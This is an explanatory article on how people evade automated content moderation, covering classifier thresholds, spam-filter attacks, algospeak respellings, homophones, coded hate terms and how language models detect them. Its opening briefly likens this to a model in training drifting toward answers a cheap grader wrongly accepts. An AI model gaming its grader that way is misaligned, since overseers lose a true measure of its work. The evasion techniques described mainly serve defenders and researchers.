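# How users evade automated content moderation, and what it suggests about training AI against cheap judges

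## Automated moderation and why people try to get past it

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and the law, and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. Large platforms do most of it with software. Some users evade the software by respelling a word, replacing it with an emoji, cropping a picture or re-cutting a video, so that the software misses the post but its audience still understands it. Companies then change their software, and users change their posts again. A similar problem arises in training AI models, where a cheap model often grades another model's answers, and the model being trained can drift towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

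Platforms rely on software to moderate content because of the volume of posts. People published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a news report on the company's own figures. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, roughly 0.4%, and automated systems detected 97.4% of those violations. Facebook and Instagram users post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of human reviewers at a little over 15,000. Even one billion posts a day would be more than 66,000 for each reviewer.

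### The path of one upload

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes how the company moderates uploaded videos. Before a video appears, automated systems examine its images, audio, title, description and keywords. If they find no possible violation, the video goes up. If they find one with high confidence, they remove the video without human review. TikTok reserves this for clear-cut cases, such as nudity. Less certain cases go to a human moderator, who removes the video or lets it through.

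Part of the automated check compares new content with material that somebody has already judged. The software computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, and looks for a close match on a list. TikTok uses lists of known child sexual abuse imagery from two charities, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation. The technique is fairly old. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* dates YouTube's copyright-matching system to 2007, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which detects child abuse images, to 2009, and the large platforms' shared database of terrorist material to 2016.

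A newly filmed video won't match anything on a list, so the platform also needs classifiers, which are models that score how likely new content is to break a rule. TikTok runs separate classifiers for objects in the picture, sound and text, and has begun to add large language models, which can use more of the context.

Human moderators review only a small share of content. TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Platforms select content for human review based on the likely damage as well as the classifier's uncertainty. Meta ranks posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate a rule. TikTok sends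 videos back for a second look once they have drawn many views. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the classifiers.

Both automated checks are cheap because they reuse human judgment. Once somebody decides that an image is illegal, a computer only has to compare short strings to find copies. This works especially well for child abuse imagery because, according to TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide for trust-and-safety staff, effectively no context would make a known image acceptable. Matching also spares reviewers from looking at the image again, and Meta (2022) released a free matching tool with small companies in mind. The makers of a classifier pay for labelled examples and training, and can then score billions of posts at a small cost for each.

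A classifier that gives a low score to a certain altered spelling will also keep doing so for every user who tries it until the company changes the model, whereas a tired moderator who lets one bad post through may well stop the next copy. Looking for such errors can therefore be worthwhile, because whoever finds one can use it many times and tell others.

### Two kinds of error

A missed violation is rule-breaking content that the tool lets through. A wrongful flag is permitted content that the tool marks as a violation. A classifier produces a score, and the company has to choose the score at which it acts, trading one error against the other.

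Take 10,000 posts, of which 100 break a rule, and a classifier with scores from 0 to 1:

| The platform removes posts scoring above | Violations removed | Missed violations | Wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 250 |

Lowering the threshold catches 25 more violations but also removes 230 more permitted posts. At 0.7, the tool wrongly removes only 2.5% of permitted posts, but these make up three out of four removals because violations are so rare. A company that fears angering users will set the threshold high and accept missing more violations.

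A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, though someone still has to pick its threshold. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that in early tests, newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

Public figures on the two errors are patchy. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, gathered the reports that eight platforms filed under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated tools. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, so about 4 flags in 100 were wrong. Recall is the share of violations that the tools catch, so they missed 48 in 100. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000, which is possible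 with that recall only because permitted posts vastly outnumber violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and X reported 0.9865, so the two companies probably didn't measure the same thing. Calculating recall requires estimating how many violations nobody found, and Trujillo and colleagues documented inconsistencies throughout the filings.

Appeals also provide evidence of wrongful flags. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels since the Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That isn't a general error rate, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. TikTok's worldwide figures for spring 2026 work out to about one reinstated video for every thirty removed,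 which probably understates wrongful removals because many people never appeal. Complaints also reveal missed violations. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, concluded that the big platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech rules (Davies, 2026), though it reviews only the cases people bring.

### Who alters content, and why

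Three quite different groups of people post altered material, and a classifier has no direct way to tell them apart.

Some users deliberately spread material they know is prohibited. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes people who disguise key words so that health misinformation stays up. Meta mentions scammers and drug sellers who use coded language. These people gain something, often money, from each post that stays up, so they are willing to work at evading moderation.

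A second group consists of ordinary users whose speech the rules allow, but who fear that a filter will suppress it. They respell or replace words as a precaution, a habit popularly known as algospeak. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, calls it "linguistic self-censorship". She told Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, that TikTok users of every background do it, and that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples in Calhoun's study came from Black, transgender and queer creators. It is hard to establish whether the fear is justified in a given case, because TikTok publishes no statistics that would settle it.

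Other people alter files without trying to evade moderation. They film a television screen with a phone, crop a picture to fit a profile, or save a clip through an app that shrinks it and adds a border. Even if the original's fingerprint is on the platform's list, the copy may not match it, and the platform then misses a violation. A count of altered copies that got past a matching system is therefore a poor measure of how many people were trying to evade it.

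The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. A filter tuned to catch respelled words will catch some drug dealers, but it will also catch many people talking about their own lives, and the dealers have more reason to find a new spelling.

### Spam filters and the first formal treatment

Researchers worked out much of the logic of evasion on email spam, two decades ago. Many filters of that time used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight:

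weight of a word = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail) ]

The filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a starting value for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. This worked well at first. But because the score is a sum, a spammer could keep the sales pitch and add words common in ordinary mail until the total fell below the threshold.

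*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's owner. The owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each error, with a much larger loss for blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change made to it. The spammer's best move is to find the changes that get the message under the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. Disguise has a limit, because a message too altered to sell the product is worth nothing to the spammer. The same limit applies to a coded post that its readers cannot decode.

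They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With no tampering, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones. Raising the penalty for wrongful blocking a hundredfold reduced wrongful blocks to 1 but increased missed spam to 165, which is the threshold trade-off again. Then they let the simulated spammer add words, subtracting 1 point for each added word and awarding 20 for each delivered message. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. It still wrongly blocked only 2 legitimate messages, because legitimate senders had changed nothing, so a company that watched only for complaints about blocked mail would have noticed no difference.

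Learning methods that allow for data shifting over time already existed, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these methods do not cover changes that depend on the classifier itself. In their tests, filters trained on one collection of mail performed only marginally worse on a different one, but a few words chosen to exploit a filter's weights destroyed its performance.

A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move did far better, with 93 missed messages and no wrongful flags. But when the two sides played repeatedly, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The words the spammer added appeared in so much spam that the filter stopped treating them as innocent, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter was trained on mail without those words and treated them as innocent again, so the spammer went back to using them. The experiment also assumed that the spammer knew everything about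 the filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They instead asked how much an attacker could learn about a filter from outside.

Their companion paper of 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, put figures on it. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, one using naive Bayes and one using maximum entropy, a method that fits the word weights directly to the task of separating spam from legitimate mail. They then worked out how many "good words" a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

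| What the spammer can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts, with no access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
| Send some 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send some 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Guessing blindly at what would get past a spam filter didn't work. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), which reviewed attacks on filters, noted that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Attackers did better with feedback from the filter, though getting it could take tens of thousands of test messages. Lowd and Meek reasoned that 100,000 tests are worthwhile to get 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. By that reasoning, a filter that protects a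 billion users is the most rewarding kind to probe.

With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other. But it was easier to beat for anyone who could test it, because it relied heavily on a small number of strongly weighted words. Its accuracy on a fixed set of old messages was a poor guide to how well it would work once spammers started looking for those words.

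The one effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often on fresh examples of the attack. Before retraining, the attacks let through more than 99% of the spam that the maximum entropy filter had been blocking. After retraining, the filter blocked about as much spam as it had before the attacks. The benefit lasts only as long as the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek wrote they could only "assume (and hope!)".

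## Altered spellings and substitute words

The spammers in Lowd and Meek's tests left the sales pitch unchanged and added harmless words to it. People on social media mostly change only the word they expect a filter to catch, writing "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". Whether the post gets through depends on the kind of moderation software.

### What people change

*Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a column in the journal *American Speech*, describes seven strategies that Calhoun and the linguist Alexia Fawcett found on TikTok. One of the most widespread is to swap letters for digits or symbols, or whole words for emoji. Some users change a word's sound, as in "seggsy" for "sexy", and some build a new word from familiar parts, as in "unalive". Others substitute a different word, such as "accountant" for "sex worker". The other strategies are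 deliberate slips of the tongue ("woke smeed" for "smoke weed"), respelling with words that sound alike, and replacements that copy the rhythm of the original.

These strategies differ in how much the reader has to know already. Anyone who says "seggs" aloud will hear "sex". "Unalive" looks odd at first, but readers understand it because it follows the ordinary English rule for negating an adjective, according to the linguist erynn young in *@lgosp3@k*. "Accountant" contains no clue, so readers must have learned its meaning elsewhere. TikTok sometimes flags videos about drug policy or extremism from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The broadcaster's staff use symbols, numbers and asterisks but avoid substitute words, because these can be specific to one language or group, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*.

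Altered spellings and substitute words are common in some places. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines abusive posts in romance video game communities. About 40% of the distinct abusive phrases its software detected on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, used slang, abbreviation or substitution, compared with 23% on Reddit. These figures include some ordinary fan slang and leave out any disguises the software failed to recognise. People may also use a word that originated as a disguise without meaning to evade a filter. Hughes and colleagues note that "unalive", for example, is now general slang.

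### What each kind of software reads

A disguised word looks different to a word list, a text-normalising step, a trained classifier and a large language model:

| Change | Word list | Normalising step | Trained classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or look-alike letters | No match | Often restores the word | Unfamiliar fragments in a familiar sentence | Usually recognises common swaps |
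| New spelling ("seggs") or new word ("unalive") | No match until someone adds it | Changes nothing | Depends on whether the training examples included it | Usually knows it if it is widespread |
| Abbreviation | No match until someone adds it | Changes nothing | Depends on the training examples | Guesses from the context |
| Emoji | No match until someone adds it | Changes nothing | Depends on the training examples | Guesses from the context |
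| Paraphrase | No match | Has nothing to restore | Scores whatever words remain | Can follow the meaning, but may misjudge it |

A word list is the simplest of these tools. The software splits a post into words and looks each one up. "Seggs" does not match "sex", so it passes. The platform can add "seggs" to the list, but then has to do the same for every later spelling. It could also search for banned words inside longer words, which catches more variants but also flags harmless words such as "Essex".

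A normalising step rewrites a post in standard characters before another tool reads it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes one such step in a system for detecting AI-written text. The software first uses a table to replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with their Latin counterparts. It needs this table because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, treats a Cyrillic "а" as a separate letter, and stripping accents doesn't change it. The software then converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain ones, strips accents (turning "é" into "e"), deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces.

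This kind of cleaning takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't help with "seggs" and "unalive", which are made of ordinary letters. The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* worked best when it was trained on raw text and only new text was cleaned, because cleaning the training examples removed the alterations it could have learned from.

A trained classifier splits text into short pieces and combines what it has learned about them and their context into a score, rather than looking words up. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) explains that altered letters turn a common word into rare or unknown pieces. The classifier has learned little about those, but the other words still contribute to the score, so an otherwise plain threat with one altered spelling may still be flagged. Once moderators have labelled enough posts containing "unalive",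 retraining gives the classifier evidence about the word, as it did with spam.

A platform can also train a model to detect the disguise itself. Huertas-García and colleagues built one that marks respelled words in five languages. It scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They generated their disguised words with software, so those invented by real users may be harder to spot. A disguised word is also not in itself a violation, since gamers have swapped letters for digits as a matter of style for decades.

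Paraphrase leaves no odd characters for a filter to find. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, offers some evidence of how classifiers handle it. Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful posts in a collection of long, explicit comments, but 52% in a collection of statements that only implied their hostility. Perspective, a free service that news sites use, missed 21% and 75%, and OpenAI's missed 26% and 33%. These gaps don't isolate the effect of rewording, because the collections differ in other ways. For example, a machine wrote many of the implicit statements. The tests also date from 2024. Still, a classifier that has learned mainly from slurs and threats will have trouble with hostility that contains neither.

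Large language models have been trained on so much text, including explanations of slang, that they can often infer an odd word from the rest of the sentence. They can still misread the characters, misunderstand the message or misjudge it. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for all three errors, using Chinese posts with some characters rebuilt from parts that look similar. Two people shown the altered characters without context named the original 99% of the time. The models stayed correct on only 75.7% of the posts they had judged correctly in unaltered form. Missed violations rose by 6.1 percentage points and wrongful flags by 4.7.

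Misreading explains only some of these failures, because models also restored messages correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. Warning them in the prompt to expect disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1 to 1.5 points. Part of the loss may have little to do with disguise. When Wang and colleagues altered only the background and left alone the words that mattered to the verdict, the models still lost 18% of their correct decisions. They had agreed with the human labels on only about 65% of the unaltered posts, and many of these verdicts were probably so close that any change could reverse them.

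### How much disguise a message can bear

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, a spammer lost something with every change to a message. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure that loss for social media posts. They propose that each further alteration lowers the chance that software detects the message, and also lowers the share of people who understand it. They model comprehension with a logistic curve, which stays high at first, then falls quickly and levels out near zero:

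U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, for instance the number of changed words, and U(d) is the share of readers who still understand. When d equals β, the exponent is zero and U(d) is one half. α sets how steeply comprehension falls. A close-knit community has a larger β than a group of strangers because its members share enough background to understand more heavily altered text.

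Fillies and colleagues define a message's "majority understandable modulation" point as the smallest amount of alteration, d, at which fewer than half of readers understand it. The overall figure is the average across messages. Detection has a curve of the same shape, D(d), with its own halfway point, which the paper confusingly calls by the same name.

Someone who wants people to understand a message and software to miss it will look for the d that makes this product largest:

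U(d) × (1 − D(d))

If 80% of readers understand a disguised post and the software catches 30% of such posts, multiplying the share of readers who understand by the share of posts that get through gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If 20% understand and the software catches 70%, the result is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. So disguise works when the software stops detecting the message before readers stop understanding it.

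For the experiment, they wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They checked that the language model GPT-4o recognised all of them as misinformation, and had it pick the six words in each that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher then altered those words using seven strategies, starting with the most important words and changing from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence in five steps. The strategies came from a classification based on 70 examples that Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, collected from TikTok creators. This produced 700 altered sentences (20 × 5 × 7).

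Seven language models then took two tests. In one, they judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. In the other, they tried to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. For GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, the fitted curves crossed the halfway mark at these numbers of altered words:

| Alteration | Detection falls to half | Reconstruction falls to half |
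|---|---|---|
| Code word (an ordinary word given a new meaning) | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that produces another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Respelling by sound | Just beyond the range tested | Not in the range tested |
| Respelling that produces no known word | Not in the range tested | Not in the range tested |

Code words disrupted detection fastest. About 2.7 of them halved the detection rate, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words. But a single code word cut correct reconstruction to 40%, while the fitted curve implies that the model still caught about 93% of sentences. Multiplying the 40% reconstructed by the 7% missed gives about 0.03. A writer who relied on code words that the audience didn't already know would therefore confuse most readers long before evading the filter.

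By contrast, the model could still reconstruct most respelled words when five words were altered, but it also still flagged more than 80% of the sentences whose respellings produced no known word. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to the long history of swaps such as "@" for "a", which language models have seen many times. A plain word list would have missed every one of these respellings, so a spelling that defeats an old filter may be useless against a newer one.

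The other models showed a similar pattern. In all seven models, code words halved detection sooner than any other strategy, after between 1.7 and 3.7 words. (The upper figure is for GPT-4o-mini, for which the paper reports 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another.) Detection fell steadily with more alteration in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction did so in 33, by a standard significance test.

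No human read any of these sentences for comprehension, and the reconstruction test is a poor substitute, especially for paraphrase. Someone who reads "face covering" knows what the writer means without guessing that the original word was "mask". Fillies and colleagues recommend pushing abusive users from paraphrase towards abbreviations, arguing that software will detect more and outsiders will understand less. Yet in their GPT-4o-mini results, abbreviations were far easier to reconstruct than paraphrases. The advice may well be right, but then the test is measuring something other than comprehension.

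The detection results also have limits. The researcher altered the words that GPT-4o itself had named as decisive, a list ordinary users don't have. Replacing the key words of a false claim can also leave a sentence that no longer claims anything, in which case "not misinformation" is arguably the right answer. All the sentences were in English and about COVID-19, a subject on which language models' training data contains many corrections. Each curve rests on six points, including the unaltered sentences, and only the code-word curve fitted the reconstruction results closely. The numbers in the table are therefore rough, and the halfway points for hate speech or drug sales could be very different.

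### Homophones on Weibo

A decade earlier, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested disguised posts on a live platform and on human readers in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*. Chinese has thousands of characters but only a few hundred basic syllables, so almost any word has others that sound the same. Weibo users were already using these homophones to discuss forbidden political subjects. The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had once censored and used a program to replace the sensitive keywords with homophones. They then published the original and disguised versions from 12 new accounts and tracked the posts for 48 hours.

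Among the posts that Weibo removed individually, the disguised ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. The comparison is uneven, because these averages cover 177 disguised posts but only 31 originals. They also leave out 62 disguised posts and 195 originals that disappeared when the accounts that carried them stopped working. About 55% of the disguised posts and 54% of the originals were still up after 48 hours, so the disguise delayed removal but did not prevent it. A delay can still matter, because it gives people longer to read a post and pass it on. Many of the originals probably survived because the accounts had no followers and many of the subjects were old news.

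Three native speakers read each disguised post, and for 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of them reported no difficulty understanding it. Yet they guessed all the original keywords in only 30% of readings. People can evidently follow a message without restoring each word, which suggests that the reconstruction test in the COVID-19 experiment underestimates how well people understand disguised posts. But these readers knew from their instructions that homophones had replaced some words, a hint that people scrolling through a feed don't get. The readers also rated their own understanding, and some may have overestimated it.

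Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated that if Weibo added the likely homophones of 422 censored keywords to its word list, it would block nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, about a fifth of everything people posted. That figure counts a post twice if it matches two keywords, but even half as many wrongful flags would be a lot for a site meant for conversation. Having staff check the matches instead would take more than 15 hours of work per keyword per day. A language model that reads the whole sentence could now do much of that checking, so the estimate of human labour is out of date. The word list alone would still block innocent posts, because most of the homophones are strings that people also write for innocent reasons.

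### Banned tags on Instagram

The program on Weibo picked a homophone at random each time, which works for a post that followers will see anyway. But a hashtag has to be predictable, because people find posts by searching for the same spelling. From 2012, Instagram blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Users who wanted to keep finding each other had to settle on new spellings.

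Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2016) tracked 17 of these tags across 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users respelled each tag in about 40 ways on average, and the variants grew more complex over time. Participation and support, measured through activity such as likes and comments, were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the variants. Users posting under the respelled tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community did, according to Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

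The summary's full headline adds that banning words "makes it worse", but these figures can't establish that. The people who learned a new spelling may already have been the most committed or the most unwell, in which case the ban would have sorted users into groups without changing how any of them behaved. The study does show that blocking a list of exact spellings failed to break up the community.

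Users also kept respelling words after their first reaction to the ban. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same community and found that spelling variation became more frequent over time. A word list that blocked only the early variants would have caught a shrinking share of what people wrote.

Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and using the results page to link to organisations that offer help. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. Users would then have less reason to respell tags, and the platform could still find them.

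## Coded references that insiders understand

A coded reference is an ordinary word, number, emoji or image that has a second meaning for insiders. The number on a sweatshirt, for example, may be a neo-Nazi code or the year its owner graduated, as Oxford University Press (2024) notes in a blog post on dog whistles, the usual name for messages that part of an audience understands and the rest overlook. Most people who post a coded reference intend only its ordinary meaning, so blocking it does more damage than blocking a hashtag respelled to get round a ban. Such respellings have few innocent uses, so Instagram could block each new one once its staff noticed it.

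### When 1% of uses are hateful

Suppose a common word appears in 10,000 posts in a day, and 1% of those posts are hateful. Blocking the word would remove 100 hateful posts and 9,900 innocent ones.

A classifier that takes the surrounding words into account will do better, but perhaps not by enough. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is:

(r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, reported a classifier that caught about 83% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 25% of innocent ones. If 1% of the posts using a code word were hateful, then out of 10,000 such posts it would catch 83 hateful ones and wrongly flag 2,475 innocent ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the share of innocent posts it wrongly flags would have to fall to about 0.8%.

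The coded meaning of a slang term can account for one per cent or less of its uses. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) searched a random 1% of all tweets from September 2022 and found 5,895 containing "smack", which is slang for heroin but usually means a blow. Only 28 of them, about 0.5%, were about opioids.

### The company names of 2016

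In September 2016, users of the "politically incorrect" board on 4chan, an anonymous message site, began replacing ethnic slurs with the names of technology companies and their products, including Google and Skype. The campaign, known as Operation Google, was partly a response to Conversation AI, Google's software for detecting abuse. A filter that blocked the word "Skype" would also block ordinary messages about arranging a call.

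The campaign got a lot of press but seems to have been small outside 4chan. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) searched a 1% sample of public tweets for five of the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in 5 of about 3 million tweets, though this count leaves out tweets that used the company names without a hashtag. On 4chan, the initial burst of use faded within days. The new words stayed in use there, but they didn't replace the old slurs, which were as common as before.

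Magu and colleagues tried to separate coded tweets from ordinary ones by context. They collected tweets containing known code words over about a month and labelled 1,048 as hateful and 951 as benign. Their classifier gave each common word a weight, much as the early spam filters did. In testing, it caught 873 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the benign ones, for an accuracy of 79.4%. About half the sample was hateful, however. If a word is nearly always innocent, the same error rates would make most of the flagged tweets false alarms, as the calculation above shows.

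The terms most strongly associated with hateful tweets included hashtags from that autumn's US election campaign, and even the highest correlation was only 0.149. A classifier that relies on such terms will probably get worse when the news changes. It will also be less reliable on tweets that repeat a code to object to it. One benign tweet in the collection listed several of the code words to warn racists that everybody now knew what they meant.

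Magu and colleagues then looked for accounts with several flagged tweets and set the threshold at four. Repeated flags are better evidence than a single one, but someone who often tweets about Skype would also be flagged repeatedly.

### Finding the code words

That classifier needed a starting list of code words. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes software that finds them. The software starts with plain words for a forbidden subject, such as drug names, and a large collection of posts from the forum being searched.

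The software finds every sentence that contains one of the plain words and blanks the word out. BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in blanks, then predicts what is missing. Some sentences are useless for this. "Why is it so hard to find ____?" could be about almost anything, while a sentence about a former "____ addict" is probably about a drug. The software therefore keeps a sentence only if one of the plain words is among BERT's five likeliest guesses. It then scores each word c in BERT's vocabulary by adding up its probability across the remaining sentences:

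w(c) = Σ h(c, m)

where h(c, m) is the probability that BERT assigns to word c in the blank of sentence m. Because Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT further on the forum's own posts, it had learned which words people there use in such places. If they write "pot" where others would write "marijuana", "pot" gets a high score.

In a test on 1.27 million Reddit posts, mostly about drugs and online black markets, 9 of the top 20 candidate code words and 36 of the top 100 appeared on a US Drug Enforcement Administration list of drug slang. For weapons and sexual terms, about 20 of the top 100 were correct. The true figures are somewhat higher because the reference lists were incomplete. When the researchers examined ten of the supposed errors on drugs, only five were wrong. These lists contain too many mistakes to be used for removing posts automatically, but a moderator can check a hundred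 words much faster than a million posts.

The method did much worse in a preliminary test on hate speech. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people use slurs interchangeably with general swearwords, so any insult fits the blank. They also had no data from people deliberately hiding from moderators. Members of a drug forum may say "pot" simply because that is their usual word for marijuana. Somebody trying to evade the software would have to disguise the rest of the sentence too, which would make it harder for readers to follow, but nobody had tested how well the software would work against such disguises.

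### Can language models recognise a new code?

A large language model can judge a word by the sentence it appears in, and it does this well for established slang. In the study of "smack", GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 tweets about opioids. It flagged only five others, all of which the human labeller had marked "unsure". Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but flagged 45 others. Those 45 were under 0.8% of the tweets that didn't clearly concern opioids, but they meant that most of Gemini's flags were wrong.

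"Smack" has meant heroin for decades, so the models' training data contained many explanations of it. To imitate new slang, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently, and replaced the ambiguous word in each with the name of a Pokémon. Four models still found 59% of the opioid tweets on average, and about 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Detecting even some of the early uses of a new term can help researchers learn what to look for.

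The 98% comes from a sample in which half the tweets were about opioids. If the same error rates held for a word that referred to opioids in only 1% of its uses, roughly two thirds of the flags would be wrong. That estimate is imprecise because the sample had only 80 tweets that weren't about opioids. The replacement also left the rest of each tweet intact, including any other signs that it was about drugs. The researchers intended the method for tracking the overdose crisis across a population and oppose using it for automated censorship.

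Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, compared coded references directly with other disguises. Two people labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, about 45% of which contained some form of indirect or coded language. The table gives the share of posts of each type that GPT-5.4 flagged:

| Type of disguise | Ordinary prompt | Prompt describing 11 types of disguise |
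|---|---|---|
| Altered letters or symbols | 80% | 94% |
| Ordinary sign given a new meaning | 56% | 71% |

Describing the possible disguises helped with both, but the model still missed far more of the ordinary signs. The improvement may be overstated, since the researchers used the same 11 types to sort the posts. About 15% of the coded expressions combined two or more types, so some new codes are probably mixtures of familiar tricks. That is encouraging, because a model could work out such a code without having seen that particular mixture.

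A code, like a respelling, doesn't necessarily break a rule, and Firoozfar and colleagues warn against using their method for automatic enforcement. Results also vary by language. On Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, GPT-5.4 was right only 58% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 70% with the longer one. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on Chinese reviews, found no model that was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, but it also wrongly flagged more.

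Seeing posts from a community can help a model understand its coded terms much better. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, define insider terms from two extremist forums, and experts judged the definitions. The model correctly defined 45% of terms from the misogynist forum Incels when given only the term and an explanation of what insider language is. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term, it got 90% right. For the white supremacist forum Stormfront, it reached only 74% with ten posts, probably because many terms there are acronyms and symbols that the surrounding text doesn't explain. Examples can also mislead. All ten posts for one term were about a helicopter with the same name.

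In other cases the missing information lies outside the text. A slur can be an attack from an outsider and a term of affection between members of the group it targets. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, argues that telling these uses apart requires knowing about the speaker, and that meanings change faster than companies update their systems. Neither a rule fixed during training nor a definition in the prompt can keep up with those changes.

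### Meanings spread across picture, sound and text

All of these tests used written text. In a video, a creator can divide a message between the picture, the soundtrack, the caption and a hashtag. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of an empty bowl, set to a slow song about wanting a perfect body. The text on screen is the single word "breakfast", and the hashtag has both an ordinary technical meaning and one known to people with eating disorders. A tool that checks each part separately will find nothing wrong, though together the parts promote not eating.

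The signs also change. Images of Korean pop stars were less common in such videos before the early 2020s, so older training examples would have given a classifier little basis for associating them with eating disorders. Shaveet and colleagues propose continually updated collections of videos, labelled by clinicians and people who know the current references. Their paper sets out a plan and some examples but doesn't measure how many such videos platforms miss.

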